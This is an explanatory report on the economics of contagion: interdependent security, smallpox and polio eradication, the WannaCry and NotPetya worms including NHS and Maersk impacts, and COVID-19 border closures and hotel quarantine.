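Losing that trust is more serious. Bauch and Earn found that a rise in perceived vaccine risk tends to reduce uptake most for the diseases with the highest R0, such as measles and whooping cough, and that coverage is hard to restore even after the perceived risk has fallen a long way. Real parents don't calculate their choices as the model assumes. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a review, finds some support for free-riding motives but concludes that trust, social norms, mandates and misinformation also matter.

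The same incentives can arise between governments. Barrett calls disease control a strategic substitute, meaning that when one country does more, its neighbours have less reason to do their share.

### Interdependent security

In some networks, a neighbour's neglect makes protection less worthwhile instead of more. In *Interdependent Security* (2002), Kunreuther and Heal first modelled airlines, which at the time could screen their own passengers' checked bags but generally did not screen bags transferred from other airlines. They then applied the model to computer networks.

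Suppose two firms share a network. A firm without protection has a 20% chance of an infection from outside and a 10% chance of passing an infection to the other firm. A firm's first infection costs it $1,000, and a second does no further damage. Protection costs $185 and doesn't cover traffic from the other firm. The table gives each firm's expected cost, using the numbers in Kunreuther and Heal's example.

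| | B buys protection | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys protection** | A: $185, B: $185 | A: $285, B: $200 |
| **A does not** | A: $200, B: $285 | A: $280, B: $280 |

If B buys protection, A should too, because A's expected cost is $185 with protection and $200 without it. If B doesn't, A shouldn't either, because its expected cost is then $285 with protection and $280 without it. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, one where both firms buy protection and one where neither does, and each firm's expected cost is $95 higher in the second. Protection is worth $200 to A if B is protected but only $180 if B isn't, because B may cause the same loss anyway. In a larger network, protection would be worth only about $77 to a firm with nine unprotected partners and about $1 to a firm with 49.

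A small payment can be enough to move the firms out of the bad equilibrium. If somebody pays A $6 to protect itself, A does so, B follows without any payment, and their combined costs fall by $190. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows how to find the smallest group whose protection would lead everyone else to protect themselves, and that no other group is cheaper to persuade. Making firms pay for infections they pass on would also work here, since failing to protect itself would then cost a firm up to $300. But the victim would have to prove where the infection came from, which is often slow and expensive.

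When neighbours neglect protection, a person has more reason to get it if it works against infected neighbours, and less reason if it doesn't. A vaccine does, so it is most valuable when few other people have it. A firewall around a shared network doesn't, and the weakest-link label fits such a network well because one infected machine can reach all the others. A patch is more like a vaccine, since it closes a flaw wherever the attack comes from. Relying on other people's patches is also risky against a worm as fast as Slammer, which could have spread among unpatched machines even if 99% of owners had patched.

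### Who paid for the end of smallpox

Smallpox fits the weakest-link account well, because the last countries to eliminate it were mostly willing but unable to do so alone. In 1967, after rich countries had eliminated it, smallpox still killed 1.5 to 2 million people in developing countries. India stood to gain about $150 million a year from eradication for an extra cost of about $17 million. According to Barrett, India and many other poor countries had tried to eliminate smallpox alone and failed because they lacked technical and managerial expertise. The international campaign supplied some of that expertise, and it didn't need critical vaccination coverage everywhere, partly because its teams vaccinated the people around each case.

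Rich countries had a strong reason to help. The United States was also saving about $150 million a year, in its case because it could stop vaccinating. At a 3% discount rate, those savings are worth about $5 billion, 50 times the roughly $100 million the campaign received in international funding over ten years. The United States would have come out far ahead even if it had paid the whole amount itself.

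Barrett estimates that eradicating smallpox saves the world $1.35 billion a year and that the benefits are about 450 times the costs, counting only international funding as a cost. Rich countries covered about a third of the cost of eliminating smallpox from poor ones, so including the rest would reduce the ratio to about 150. Barrett's earlier paper gives 90. Any of these ratios would make eradication one of the best investments governments have ever made.

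Governments nearly failed to fund smallpox eradication. The first WHO budget for the programme, $50,000 for each country that needed an eradication programme, passed by two votes. The intensified programme of 1967 had an annual budget of $2.4 million (Miller, Barrett and Henderson, *Control and Eradication*). Over the first seven years, cash donations totalled less than $200,000 a year, and Sweden later had to help close the gap. Eradication was a weakest-link task, but its funding depended on total contributions. A dollar from Sweden bought as much vaccine as one from the United States, so each donor could hope that another would pay. The benefits were also spread so thinly within each country that nobody lobbied hard for them. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, concluded that success was not inevitable, although theory suggested that it should have been.

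Most of the rich countries' saving came from ending vaccination, which leaves people without immunity, so the saving lasts only as long as nobody releases the virus again. There is no such saving with computer worms, because copies of their code survive in archives and computer owners can never safely remove the patch.

### Polio in 2026

When Barrett wrote *Eradication versus control*, the polio campaign expected to reach zero cases by around 2005, and the world expected to save $1.5 billion a year once it could stop vaccinating. Two decades later, wild polio is still endemic in two countries, Afghanistan and Pakistan. WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) lists 6 wild cases in 2021, 12 in 2023, 99 in 2024 and 52 in 2025.

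In 2026 polio cases rose in Afghanistan and fell in Pakistan. Afghanistan had 42 cases by 23 October, twice its total for 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Afghan health authorities blame the return of many refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan had six cases by early October, compared with 31 in the whole of 2025.

Pakistan is hardly free-riding. It ran four nationwide polio campaigns in 2026 that reached more than 45 million children (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026*, 2026). Five of its six cases were in one province, Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, so the weakest link may be a few districts in a country that is trying hard everywhere else. *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (Bukhari, 2026) also lists funding gaps among the threats to eradication.

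The main burden these reservoirs place on the rest of the world is continued vaccination. Ireland had its last case in 1984, but its health authorities still call for high coverage, as The Irish Times reported in *International resurgence of polio ‘poses a risk’ to Ireland’s polio-free status* (2026). Barrett argued that holding a disease at a very low level forever is never the best policy if eradication is feasible, because a little more effort would end the expense. The world has held polio at a very low level for more than 20 years. This has still worked well as a defence against the wild virus. WHO recorded nine wild cases outside the endemic countries in 2021 and 2022, and none from then until August 2026.

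Vaccine-derived polio is now more common than wild polio. The oral vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can spread from child to child where coverage is low and regain the ability to paralyse. WHO counted 227 cases of the main vaccine-derived type in 2025, more than four times the number of wild cases, and another 65 in the first seven months of 2026. Ending wild transmission in Afghanistan and Pakistan would not stop these outbreaks. If one country kept using the oral vaccine after the others had stopped, it would also expose them to the vaccine virus, so countries will have to stop using it together.

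## How did WannaCry and NotPetya cause worldwide damage from single entry points?

WannaCry and NotPetya were computer worms that struck less than seven weeks apart in 2017. Both used EternalBlue, a stolen exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed to break into Windows computers through their file-sharing service. It worked over a network and didn't need a password or anyone to open an email. TechCentral reported that a gang known as the Shadow Brokers got hold of it in 2016, along with other NSA tools, and published it in April 2017.

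Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw in March, before the leak. Users of supported Windows versions had about two months to install it before WannaCry arrived on 12 May, and more than three months before NotPetya on 27 June.

### WannaCry and the National Health Service

WannaCry was ransomware, meaning it encrypted a victim's files and demanded money to restore them. It spread as a worm. Each infected machine tried random internet addresses, as Slammer had in 2003, and used EternalBlue on any machine it found with the flaw. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official inquiry into the effects on the UK's National Health Service (NHS), the attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

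Many NHS computers lacked Microsoft's March patch, so WannaCry could infect them even though nobody had aimed it at the NHS. NHS Digital, which ran the service's national IT systems, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking hospitals to install the patch, but the health department had no formal way of checking whether they did. NHS Digital had also inspected the security of 88 of England's 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, and none had passed. Some hospitals still used Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing patches, but most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7 and needed only the March patch.

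WannaCry locked staff out of their computers at 34 NHS trusts and 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption but no infection. Some had shut down their email as a precaution, and others relied on records held by an infected trust. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The worm infected only about 1% of NHS diagnostic equipment, but hospitals disconnected more of it for safety.

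Luck partly determined which trusts suffered. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the midlands and the east of England, and NHS England thinks this is because the worm reached them earlier in the day, before somebody switched it off. The auditors found no clear link between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership. Infected trusts tended to be large, and organisations with large Windows networks were among the worst affected because the worm could spread through them automatically.

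### The accidental off-switch

Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher, accidentally stopped WannaCry on its first day. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), written under the name MalwareTech, he describes obtaining a copy of the worm after seeing reports of hospital systems failing across the UK. When he ran it on a test machine, he noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address, so he registered the address for £8.50.

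Hutchins had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year. Criminals often use them to send commands to infected machines, so whoever owns the address can count the victims, warn them and sometimes take control. He didn't yet know that WannaCry shut itself down whenever it got an answer from this address. An employee told him that registering it had set off the encryption. Hutchins then tested the worm twice. Nothing happened when the address was reachable, but the worm encrypted the test machine when he blocked it.

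He suspects that WannaCry's creators intended the check as a defence against researchers. Some test systems answer every request for a web address, even one that doesn't exist, so an answer suggested that somebody was studying the program. But every copy checked the same address, so registering that address made any copy that could reach it shut down before infecting other machines. In the formula for worms that guess addresses, this cut the number of seconds infected to almost zero but left the number of vulnerable machines unchanged.

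This was a best-shot contribution, but a fragile one. Hutchins warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again. A version with a different address appeared within three days, and the security company Check Point registered that address too, according to Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017). The original worm never entirely went away. *WannaCry* (2017) by Kryptos Logic, the company that ran the off-switch, reports that the switch had blocked about 900 million attempted attacks by December 2017.

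### How one accounting program carried NotPetya abroad

NotPetya was an attack on Ukraine that the CIA attributed to Russian military intelligence in January 2018. The attackers broke into the update service of M.E.Doc, a tax-reporting program used by Ukrainian firms, and sent out the worm in an update. The worm displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had built in no proper way to restore the files, so their aim was evidently destruction.

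A foreign company was exposed if it had a Ukrainian office that used M.E.Doc. The program fetched its updates automatically, and the computer running it was often on the same network as the rest of the company. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) reports that more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine encountered NotPetya, which then appeared in 64 other countries. It crossed borders mainly through companies' internal networks. According to Offshore Energy's *Maersk*, the Danish shipping group Maersk said that the worm spread rapidly within a company's network but not between networks or across the internet.

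Inside a network, NotPetya could spread in two ways. It used EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit, both of which the March patch blocked. It also collected the login details of everyone logged in to an infected machine and used them to log in to other machines. An administrator's account might give it access to every computer in the company. Patched computers still accepted these logins, because the patch only fixed a flaw in the file-sharing service. The worm also took lists of network addresses from the company's own servers, so it could find other machines much more easily than a worm that guesses addresses.

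In the attacks that Microsoft investigated, NotPetya did most of its damage through stolen logins. Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* (2018) suggests that this was because many organisations had rushed to install the patch after WannaCry. One organisation had patched 97% of its machines, and NotPetya still spread throughout its network. If the worm had relied on the exploits alone, it could have infected at most the remaining 3%. Coverage was almost the same as when the patch had made WannaCry harmless to such a network, but the effectiveness of the protection, E in the formula for R, had fallen to nearly zero.

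### Maersk

NotPetya entered the network of Maersk, which carried about a fifth of the world's shipping trade, through a user in the company's Odessa office. Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's head of information security the following year, said that most of the damage happened within seven minutes (Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*). His predecessor, Adam Banks, ordered the whole network shut down, but this took six to eight hours. In the Copenhagen office, eight of 3,492 computers still worked.

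Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* gives Banks's account of the recovery. Maersk had usable backups of some systems, but the index to them was on an infected server. It had also lost its working copies of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that records a company's user accounts and what each may open. Maersk had kept several in case one failed, but they were all online and NotPetya destroyed them together.

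The exception was in Lagos, where a power cut had taken the local server off the network before the worm could reach it. Maersk sent its corporate jet for the server's hard drive and rebuilt its accounts from that copy, which Banks thought saved as much as four weeks. Powell's main advice to other companies was to invest in offline backups, which are protected as the Lagos server was, by being disconnected from the network.

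Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, but full recovery took three months. During the outage, it didn't know what was in its millions of containers or how to deliver them. Terminal workers in New York and New Jersey went back to paper, and employees coordinated through WhatsApp on their own phones. They handled about 80% of the normal volume by hand. Six of the group's nine businesses, including energy, kept operating normally, according to a company statement in Automotive Logistics.

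### Losses at firms that never caught the worm

A company with no infected computers could still lose money to NotPetya if it depended on a supplier that was infected. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) estimated these losses in *Pirates without Borders*. They searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for listed firms outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya had hit directly. Eight of these firms had the supply-chain data needed for the estimate.

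| Firm | Reported cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million | Manufacturing, research and sales disrupted; some vaccine orders unfilled |
| FedEx (delivery) | $400 million | European subsidiary still using manual processes six weeks later |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | Container business paralysed |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | Global logistics disrupted |
| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing stopped at several sites |
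| Nuance (speech software) | $92 million | Hospitals lost dictation and transcription services |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | Sites without email for days |
| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Damage limited because its systems were not fully integrated |

Crosignani and colleagues then used a database of business relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of these firms. They compared the change in each one's profits after the attack with the change at firms of similar size in the same industry and country. This difference-in-differences method subtracts the second change from the first to remove whatever would have happened anyway. Suppose two similar American firms make medical equipment, and one ships with Maersk while the other uses a competitor with no Ukrainian office. If their profits moved together before June 2017 and then diverged, NotPetya is a likely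 cause.

Customers' annual operating profits fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the comparison firms, about a quarter of the median firm's profits. The losses were concentrated among customers with four or fewer suppliers in the affected industry, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. The attack had no significant effect on the infected firms' suppliers or on their customers' customers. Most of the affected customers could absorb their losses with cash and bank credit, and they didn't cut jobs or investment.

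Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' losses at $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight infected firms reported. This figure is much less certain than the finding that customers lost money. Their summary statistics give $7.3 billion if customers lost 1.3% of their *profits*, but the measured loss was 1.3% of their *assets*. For the same firms, a loss of that share of assets would exceed $100 billion a year, which is hard to believe when most of the stoppages lasted three or four weeks. The most likely explanation is that smaller customers lost proportionally more, so the average shouldn't be applied to the very large firms that own most of the assets. The average is also imprecise, with a standard error nearly half its size.

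### Why nobody knows the total damage

Published damage totals for the two attacks are rough. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. They think a worst-case version of either could have cost around $100 billion.

The $1.8 billion from the eight firms is a minimum for NotPetya, since it leaves out Ukraine itself, hospitals, government agencies and every private company. Many victims never said anything. Powell believed that about 600 companies had suffered damage, including two American companies, which he declined to name, that were hit harder than Maersk. Banks put the number at 7,000, though he may have been counting companies that were exposed to the attack rather than damaged by it.

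Even the cost to Maersk is uncertain. *World's biggest shipper* (2017) reported that in August 2017 the company expected to lose between $200 million and $300 million. Eight years later, Banks said that the attack and recovery had cost $700 million, excluding lost revenue. Lost revenue is also hard to interpret. Beiersdorf's 35 million euros of missing sales in one quarter were only delayed until the next, and a container that went with one of Maersk's competitors was a loss to Maersk but not to the world economy.

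The usual estimate is that WannaCry infected 200,000 computers, but an expert told the US Congress that the true number was probably between one and two million (Health Data Management's *WannaCry infected more systems globally than initially reported*). Much of the evidence comes from counting connections to the web address that served as WannaCry's off-switch. The cybercrime researcher Gary Warner objected that a machine which reached that address had escaped harm, so these connections are better counted as attempts than as infections (Newswise's *Cybercrime expert says computer infection rate of WannaCry attack may not be*). The cost per machine is also unclear. The NHS, the best-documented victim, never worked out what the disruption had cost it.

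The attackers' takings were trivial in comparison. When Warner looked, shortly after the attack, victims had paid WannaCry's authors less than $60,000.

### Why one entry was enough

WannaCry could start almost anywhere and spread widely because hundreds of thousands of machines had the same flaw and could be reached from the internet or from an infected machine on the same network.

Unlike WannaCry, NotPetya hardly spread from one company to another, so R between companies was close to zero. It still did worldwide damage because a single release, the corrupted update, reached many companies at once. It then spread within each company's network, where R was very high because the machines accepted each other's logins. Maersk's offices resembled the firms in Kunreuther and Heal's model, where the protection a firm buys doesn't cover traffic from a partner on the same network. The Copenhagen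 office could have patched every computer it owned and still been open to an attack through the Odessa office.

So the weak point was a program that many companies had to trust, combined with administrator accounts that worked across a whole company, and not just the worst-protected machine. Patching the last 3% of machines would not have fixed either problem.

### The case that hardening worked

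Most organisations got through both attacks without serious harm, partly because of ordinary precautions. Two thirds of English NHS trusts reported no disruption from WannaCry. The National Audit Office concluded that all the infected NHS organisations could have protected themselves with fairly simple measures, either by installing the patch or, even without it, by managing their firewalls properly.

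Separation inside a company seems to have helped against NotPetya. WPP, whose systems were only partly connected, lost a twentieth as much as Maersk. This is weak evidence on its own, because an advertising group can work without its computers more easily than a container line can. Microsoft also had an infected device in Ukraine, which belonged to one of its vendors. Its head of security recalled that the company had "seconds to make the decision" and cut the whole country off from its network (ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks*). Maersk made a similar decision, but only after the worm had crossed its network.

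Both outbreaks were also short. WannaCry stopped locking new machines on its first evening, and Maersk contained NotPetya within a day and returned to its normal volume of business in two weeks. But this is weak evidence that the victims' defences worked. WannaCry's developers had mistakenly left an off-switch in their code. NotPetya restarted each computer soon after infecting it, which left little time to infect others, and Channel Post MEA reported that Microsoft thought NotPetya's developers had limited its reach on purpose. The rush to patch between May and June is better evidence for hardening, because in less than seven weeks it seems to have left NotPetya relying mainly on stolen logins.

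## Did closing borders keep COVID-19 out?

In 2020 countries tried to protect themselves from COVID-19 by cutting each other off, as Microsoft had cut Ukraine off from its network during NotPetya. Nearly all of them used some kind of travel measure, from health questionnaires to closed borders, according to *Understanding the secondary outcomes of international travel measures during the covid-19 pandemic*. In most places these measures delayed the virus by days or weeks. New Zealand, Australia, Taiwan and several Pacific islands kept it out, or kept it very rare, for more than a year, but most of them did much more than close their borders.

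Border controls are a form of target-by-target defence in which each target is a whole country. They reduce how often the virus enters but don't change R inside the country, so once an outbreak starts, it grows as fast as it would have without them.

### Why blocking 90% of arrivals buys two weeks

Suppose that one infected traveller a day reaches a country, and that infections abroad double every 4.2 days. Two weeks later, ten infected travellers a day will be arriving. If the country blocks 90% of them, it gets one a day, which is what it had at the start. The control has bought two weeks. In general,

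delay = doubling time × log2(1 / (1 − share blocked))

Blocking 90% leaves a tenth of the arrivals, and it takes 3.3 doublings to make up a factor of ten.

| Share of infected arrivals blocked | Doublings bought | Delay if infections abroad double every 2.5 days | Every 4.2 days | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 days | 4 days | 30 days |
| 90% | 3.3 | 8 days | 14 days | 100 days |
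| 99% | 6.6 | 17 days | 28 days | 199 days |
| 99.9% | 10 | 25 days | 42 days | 299 days |

Each tenfold reduction in the share of infected travellers let through adds the same number of days, but is usually much harder to achieve than the last. At a doubling time of 4.2 days, a country that wanted to wait a year for a vaccine would have to hold out for 87 doublings, letting through fewer than one infected traveller in 10^26. Real epidemics slow down long before that, and the last column shows how much slower growth lengthens the delay. A border that delays a fast-growing epidemic by two weeks delays a slow one by more than three months.

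The formula assumes that the virus isn't already spreading inside the country. It also doesn't account for chance. Many introductions die out by chance, but when the number of introductions keeps doubling, one soon starts an outbreak.

A delay also does little to reduce the number of people who eventually catch the disease. The review *Lessons from past pandemics* describes a model of the 2009 flu pandemic in Hong Kong, in which cutting air travel from infected regions by 99% delayed the peak by up to two weeks. Also restricting land travel from China extended the delay to about three and a half weeks. Cutting travel by 90% or 99% reduced the size of the epidemic by no more than 10%.

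### The Wuhan travel ban

China stopped travel out of Wuhan on 23 January 2020. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus* (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020) estimated the effect by simulating the spread of the virus between more than 3,200 areas around the world, using real data on flights and ground travel. The researchers adjusted R0 until the simulation matched the number of infected travellers that other countries had detected. This gave an R0 of 2.57 and the doubling time of 4.2 days used above.

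The ban delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only about three days. In the model, about 7,500 people outside Wuhan already had the virus the day before the ban, so other cities had their own outbreaks. *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days of the COVID-19 epidemic in China*, by Tian and colleagues, also found that the restrictions came too late to stop the virus from reaching 262 cities within 28 days. Timing seems to have mattered for individual cities too. Those that restricted travel before they detected a case later had fewer cases than those that waited, according to the review *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*.

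The ban helped other countries more. The number of infected travellers leaving mainland China fell by 77% in early February, but within a few weeks it was rising again, as Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen replaced Wuhan as the main sources.

Chinazzi and colleagues also simulated cuts in all travel to and from mainland China. With a 40% cut, other countries would have detected 170 imported cases a day by 1 March, and with a 90% cut, 35 a day. If transmission within China also fell by a quarter, those figures dropped to 26 and 5. The 40% cut combined with lower transmission therefore led to fewer detected imported cases than the 90% cut alone.

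### When imported cases matter

In *Effect of internationally imported cases on internal spread of COVID-19*, Russell and colleagues (2020) examined how much difference imported cases made once the virus had spread worldwide. For each country, they estimated how many infected people would have arrived on an average day without travel restrictions, and compared this with the number of new local infections.

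Russell and colleagues estimated that, if travel had not fallen, imported cases would have made up more than 10% of new infections in 102 of 136 countries in May 2020. By September the virus was spreading widely inside many more countries, and imports would have made up no more than 10% in 106 of 162. With that autumn's reduced travel, they made up less than 1% in 44 countries. The estimates used only flight data, so they may not hold for countries with busy land borders, and *Travel restrictions must be used in a targeted way to be effective* (Medical Xpress, 2020) adds that they may be too high.

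They concluded that strict travel restrictions make a real difference in countries that have few local cases and many arrivals, or where the epidemic is close to the threshold between growing and shrinking. At an R of 0.9, for example, each imported case leads to ten cases on average, so keeping out one infected traveller a day prevents ten infections a day. At an R of 1.5, with thousands of people already infected, the same traveller hardly affects the total.

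### How good the evidence is

Burns and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of travel measures in Cochrane's *Can international travel-related control measures contain the spread of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). Forty-nine were modelling studies, including all 31 on closing borders or reducing travel. Most predicted some benefit, but the predicted delay ranged from less than a day to 85 days. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, meaning that the true effects probably differ substantially from the estimates. *International Travel-Related Control Measures to contain The Covid-19 Pandemic*, a 2022 update, added 17 studies and didn't change the conclusions.

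A very low rating reflects how hard border closures are to study, and is not evidence that they don't work. No government would let researchers decide at random whether it closed its border, and countries that closed early usually took other measures early too, so the effects are hard to separate. The delay formula also predicts roughly this wide a range of estimates, because the result depends heavily on the epidemic's growth abroad.

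Evidence on screening was somewhat more direct, because researchers could test travellers and count the infections that screening missed. In eight of the nine real-world studies of screening for symptoms or known exposure, it caught fewer than 54% of infected travellers. By the formula, that gives a delay of about five days. Testing caught between 58% and 90%, which gives a delay of between five days and two weeks. According to the review, a quarantine of at least ten days could largely prevent travellers from spreading the virus if they obeyed it.

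### The Omicron bans

Governments tried again in November 2021, when scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant. Within days, Britain, the European Union, the United States and many others had restricted travel from the region, but too late to keep Omicron out. Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples from 19 and 23 November, before South Africa alerted WHO on the 24th. Genetic analysis also showed that six of England's eight largest Omicron lineages were already spreading when southern Africa reported the variant. By mid-December, 77 countries had found it.

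Omicron infections doubled every two or three days at first, so even a ban that blocked 90% of infected arrivals would have delayed the spread by only seven to ten days. The actual bans blocked a much smaller share, because they covered a few African countries while Omicron arrived from elsewhere, and most let citizens come home.

A week might still have helped countries give booster doses to old people. But South Africa complained that the bans punished it for finding the variant quickly. The complaint was reasonable, because a government that expects a ban has a reason to report the next variant later. If it reported a week later, other countries could lose all the time they would gain from their bans.

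### The places that kept it out

The successful countries closed their borders early and then dealt with the few infections that still got in. Australia halted flights from China in February 2020 and barred most foreigners from 20 March, as *A modelling analysis of the effectiveness of second wave COVID-19 response strategies* describes. From late March it made returning residents spend 14 days in a supervised hotel. New Zealand did much the same, and used a strict lockdown to eliminate the infections it already had. Both countries tested widely and traced the contacts of each case.

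Taiwan started checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. It relied on masks, contact tracing and home quarantine, which it enforced by tracking people's phones. It went more than 250 days in 2020 without a local case and never had a national lockdown that year. Tonga and Kiribati, which had far less capacity to test and trace, shut out nearly everyone and had no community outbreak until early 2022.

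PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre whose academics favour elimination, reports that countries which pursued it had little or no excess mortality (deaths above the normal number) in 2020 and 2021. New Zealand had about 50 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021. The total has since risen to about 5,500, according to *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), the second report of the Royal Commission inquiry into the country's response.

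Estimates of the lives saved in New Zealand range from thousands (PHCC) to tens of thousands (a Guardian report republished by UNMC). New Zealand would have lost about 18,000 people at the American death rate, so a figure of around 12,000 lives saved seems plausible. The comparison is rough because the two countries differ in many ways besides their border policies.

New Zealand's response also had large downsides. The government spent roughly a fifth of a year's GDP on the pandemic, though countries that let the virus in spent heavily too. It rationed quarantine rooms, for a time by lottery, so many citizens couldn't get home. The Royal Commission heard from people who lost their jobs because of vaccine mandates, and found that some New Zealanders had lost all faith in government.

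Life inside a closed border could still be fairly normal. The inquiry's first report found that New Zealand spent less time in lockdown than many other countries. The Australian Capital Territory, which contains Canberra, had no local COVID-19 restrictions in the first half of 2021, according to *Public health interventions successfully mitigated multiple incursions of SARS-CoV-2 Delta variant*.

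### How one family's infection closed Melbourne

Victoria, the state that contains Melbourne, set up its quarantine hotels in 36 hours without an existing plan, although a national review of the 2009 flu pandemic had recommended examining quarantine policy. The COVID-19 Hotel Quarantine Inquiry's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2020) reports that 21,821 travellers passed through the hotels in three months and 236 of them tested positive.

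Four of those 236 were a family who arrived from Bangladesh on 9 May 2020. On 15 May officials moved them to the Rydges, a hotel for infected guests. Ten days later, two security guards and a hotel employee developed symptoms.

The inquiry's chapter *Outbreaks at Rydges and Stamford hotels* (2020) describes how the virus could have reached hotel workers. Guards and ordinary hotel staff cleaned areas that infected guests passed through, and many had little understanding of how to use protective equipment. Rydges didn't get a thorough clean until 28 May, and health officials waited until 30 May to send all exposed staff into quarantine. Guards often had several jobs and lived in crowded homes, and some infected people hid their contacts from contact tracers. One of those contacts, a housemate, travelled to Queensland and tested positive there.

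A virus picks up small mutations as it spreads, so people with nearly identical viruses probably caught them from the same chain of infection. *Genomics-informed responses in the elimination of COVID-19 in Victoria, Australia* (Lane, Sherry and colleagues, 2021) compared the viruses of 10,584 people who caught COVID-19 locally during the second wave, and traced 10,416 of them (98.4%) to the breach at the Rydges. Two further breaches at another hotel, the Stamford Plaza, led to 145 and 26 of the sequenced cases. The inquiry had earlier attributed about 90% of cases to the Rydges and just under 10% to the Stamford.

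The wave caused more than 18,000 infections and 800 deaths, nearly nine in ten of Australia's COVID-19 deaths that year. Many of the dead lived in care homes. The inquiry made no legal finding about who had caused the deaths, but it accepted that the second wave came from the two hotels. The lockdown that followed lasted three months, according to InDaily's *Ex-minister, top cop question responsibility for Victoria’s hotel quarantine fiasco* (2020). It worked, and as far as Lane and colleagues could tell in early 2021, nobody in Australia had tested positive for that strain since 29 October 2020.

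Three breaches from 236 infected guests is a failure rate of about one in 80, so the hotels contained nearly 99% of the infections that reached them. With two or three infected guests arriving every day, that still meant about one breach a month. A country that relies on quarantine therefore also has to stop the outbreaks that escape it.

Responding quickly seems to have made a large difference. The Stamford had 26 infected guards, many more than the Rydges, but officials cleaned it within a day of learning of the outbreak and immediately sent home everyone who had worked there recently. The inquiry thought this was why fewer infections followed, though chance may have played a part, since there were only two hotels to compare.

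New South Wales took in more than half of the travellers who returned to Australia by air and had no comparable outbreak up to March 2021. *Documenting elimination of co-circulating COVID-19 clusters using genomics in New South Wales* credits active case finding and contact tracing, helped by genetic sequencing.

### Why faster variants ended exclusion

New South Wales had been lucky until June 2021, when a driver who carried aircrew in Sydney caught the Delta variant. The outbreak spread to Canberra, and in August a traveller from Sydney brought it to Auckland. New Zealand locked down again, and Auckland stayed locked down for more than three months, but this time cases never returned to zero.

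The original virus had an R0 of 2.57, so a response that prevented 65% of transmissions brought R down to 0.9, and the outbreak died out. Delta had an R0 of around 5, so the same response left R at 1.75. Getting back to 0.9 would have required preventing 82% of transmissions in a population already tired of restrictions. Contact tracers also had less time to find each contact before that person infected somebody else.

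The Royal Commission concluded that elimination was no longer feasible against the new variants, and that New Zealand had been too slow to adapt its response to them. Vaccines had also reduced the benefit of continuing to pursue elimination. The government gave it up in October 2021 and tried to limit the harm from the virus instead.

Omicron then reached the places that had so far kept the virus out. In January 2022, one of the first flights into Kiribati after the country reopened its border carried 54 passengers, all vaccinated. They had tested negative before leaving, but 36 tested positive on arrival, and the virus soon spread through the islands.

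A country with strong border controls could keep the original virus out, but it could not stop the virus from evolving in countries that had failed to contain it. Delta emerged in India and Omicron probably in southern Africa. New Zealand's border controls protected it from infected travellers for a year and a half, then failed against a variant that spread about twice as easily as the original.

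### What the delay was worth

The delay greatly benefited New Zealand because people used it to get vaccinated. PHCC notes that border controls and lockdowns helped prevent widespread infection until most of the population had received a vaccine. In its first report, the inquiry likewise called vaccination, combined with elimination, fundamental to the response's success, according to 1News' *First phase of Royal Commission report into Covid-19 response released* (2024). Most New Zealanders who have had COVID-19 caught it after being vaccinated.

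Hong Kong also kept the virus rare for two years, but the delay did less good there because many of its oldest residents were still unvaccinated when Omicron arrived. About 9,000 people died in a few months in early 2022, slightly more per head than in New Zealand over the whole pandemic.

Few countries could have copied New Zealand. It is a remote island state, it closed its border while it had few cases, and it could afford to support people who couldn't work. Geography wasn't the only factor, since Vietnam has long land borders and had only 35 COVID-19 deaths by April 2021. Britain is an island, but by the time it locked down in March 2020, travellers had already started more than a thousand separate chains of infection there. Closing the border would not have stopped those chains, so Britain would first have had to eliminate the virus at home, with a longer and stricter lockdown, and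 then quarantine nearly everyone who arrived until a vaccine was ready.

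## How does actual patching and vaccination compare with the coverage needed?

Most New Zealanders got vaccinated, but uptake of vaccines and patches is usually too low to stop the most contagious threats. Measles vaccination is below critical coverage worldwide, and computer owners rarely patch enough machines to stop a fast worm. In the United States, no more children get the polio vaccine than the measles vaccine, but polio vaccination is above critical coverage because polio is less contagious.

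| Protection | Coverage needed | Coverage achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccine, worldwide, 2025 | 96% with two doses | 84% with at least one dose, 77% with two |
| Measles vaccine, American kindergartners, 2025–26 | 96% with two doses | 92.4% |
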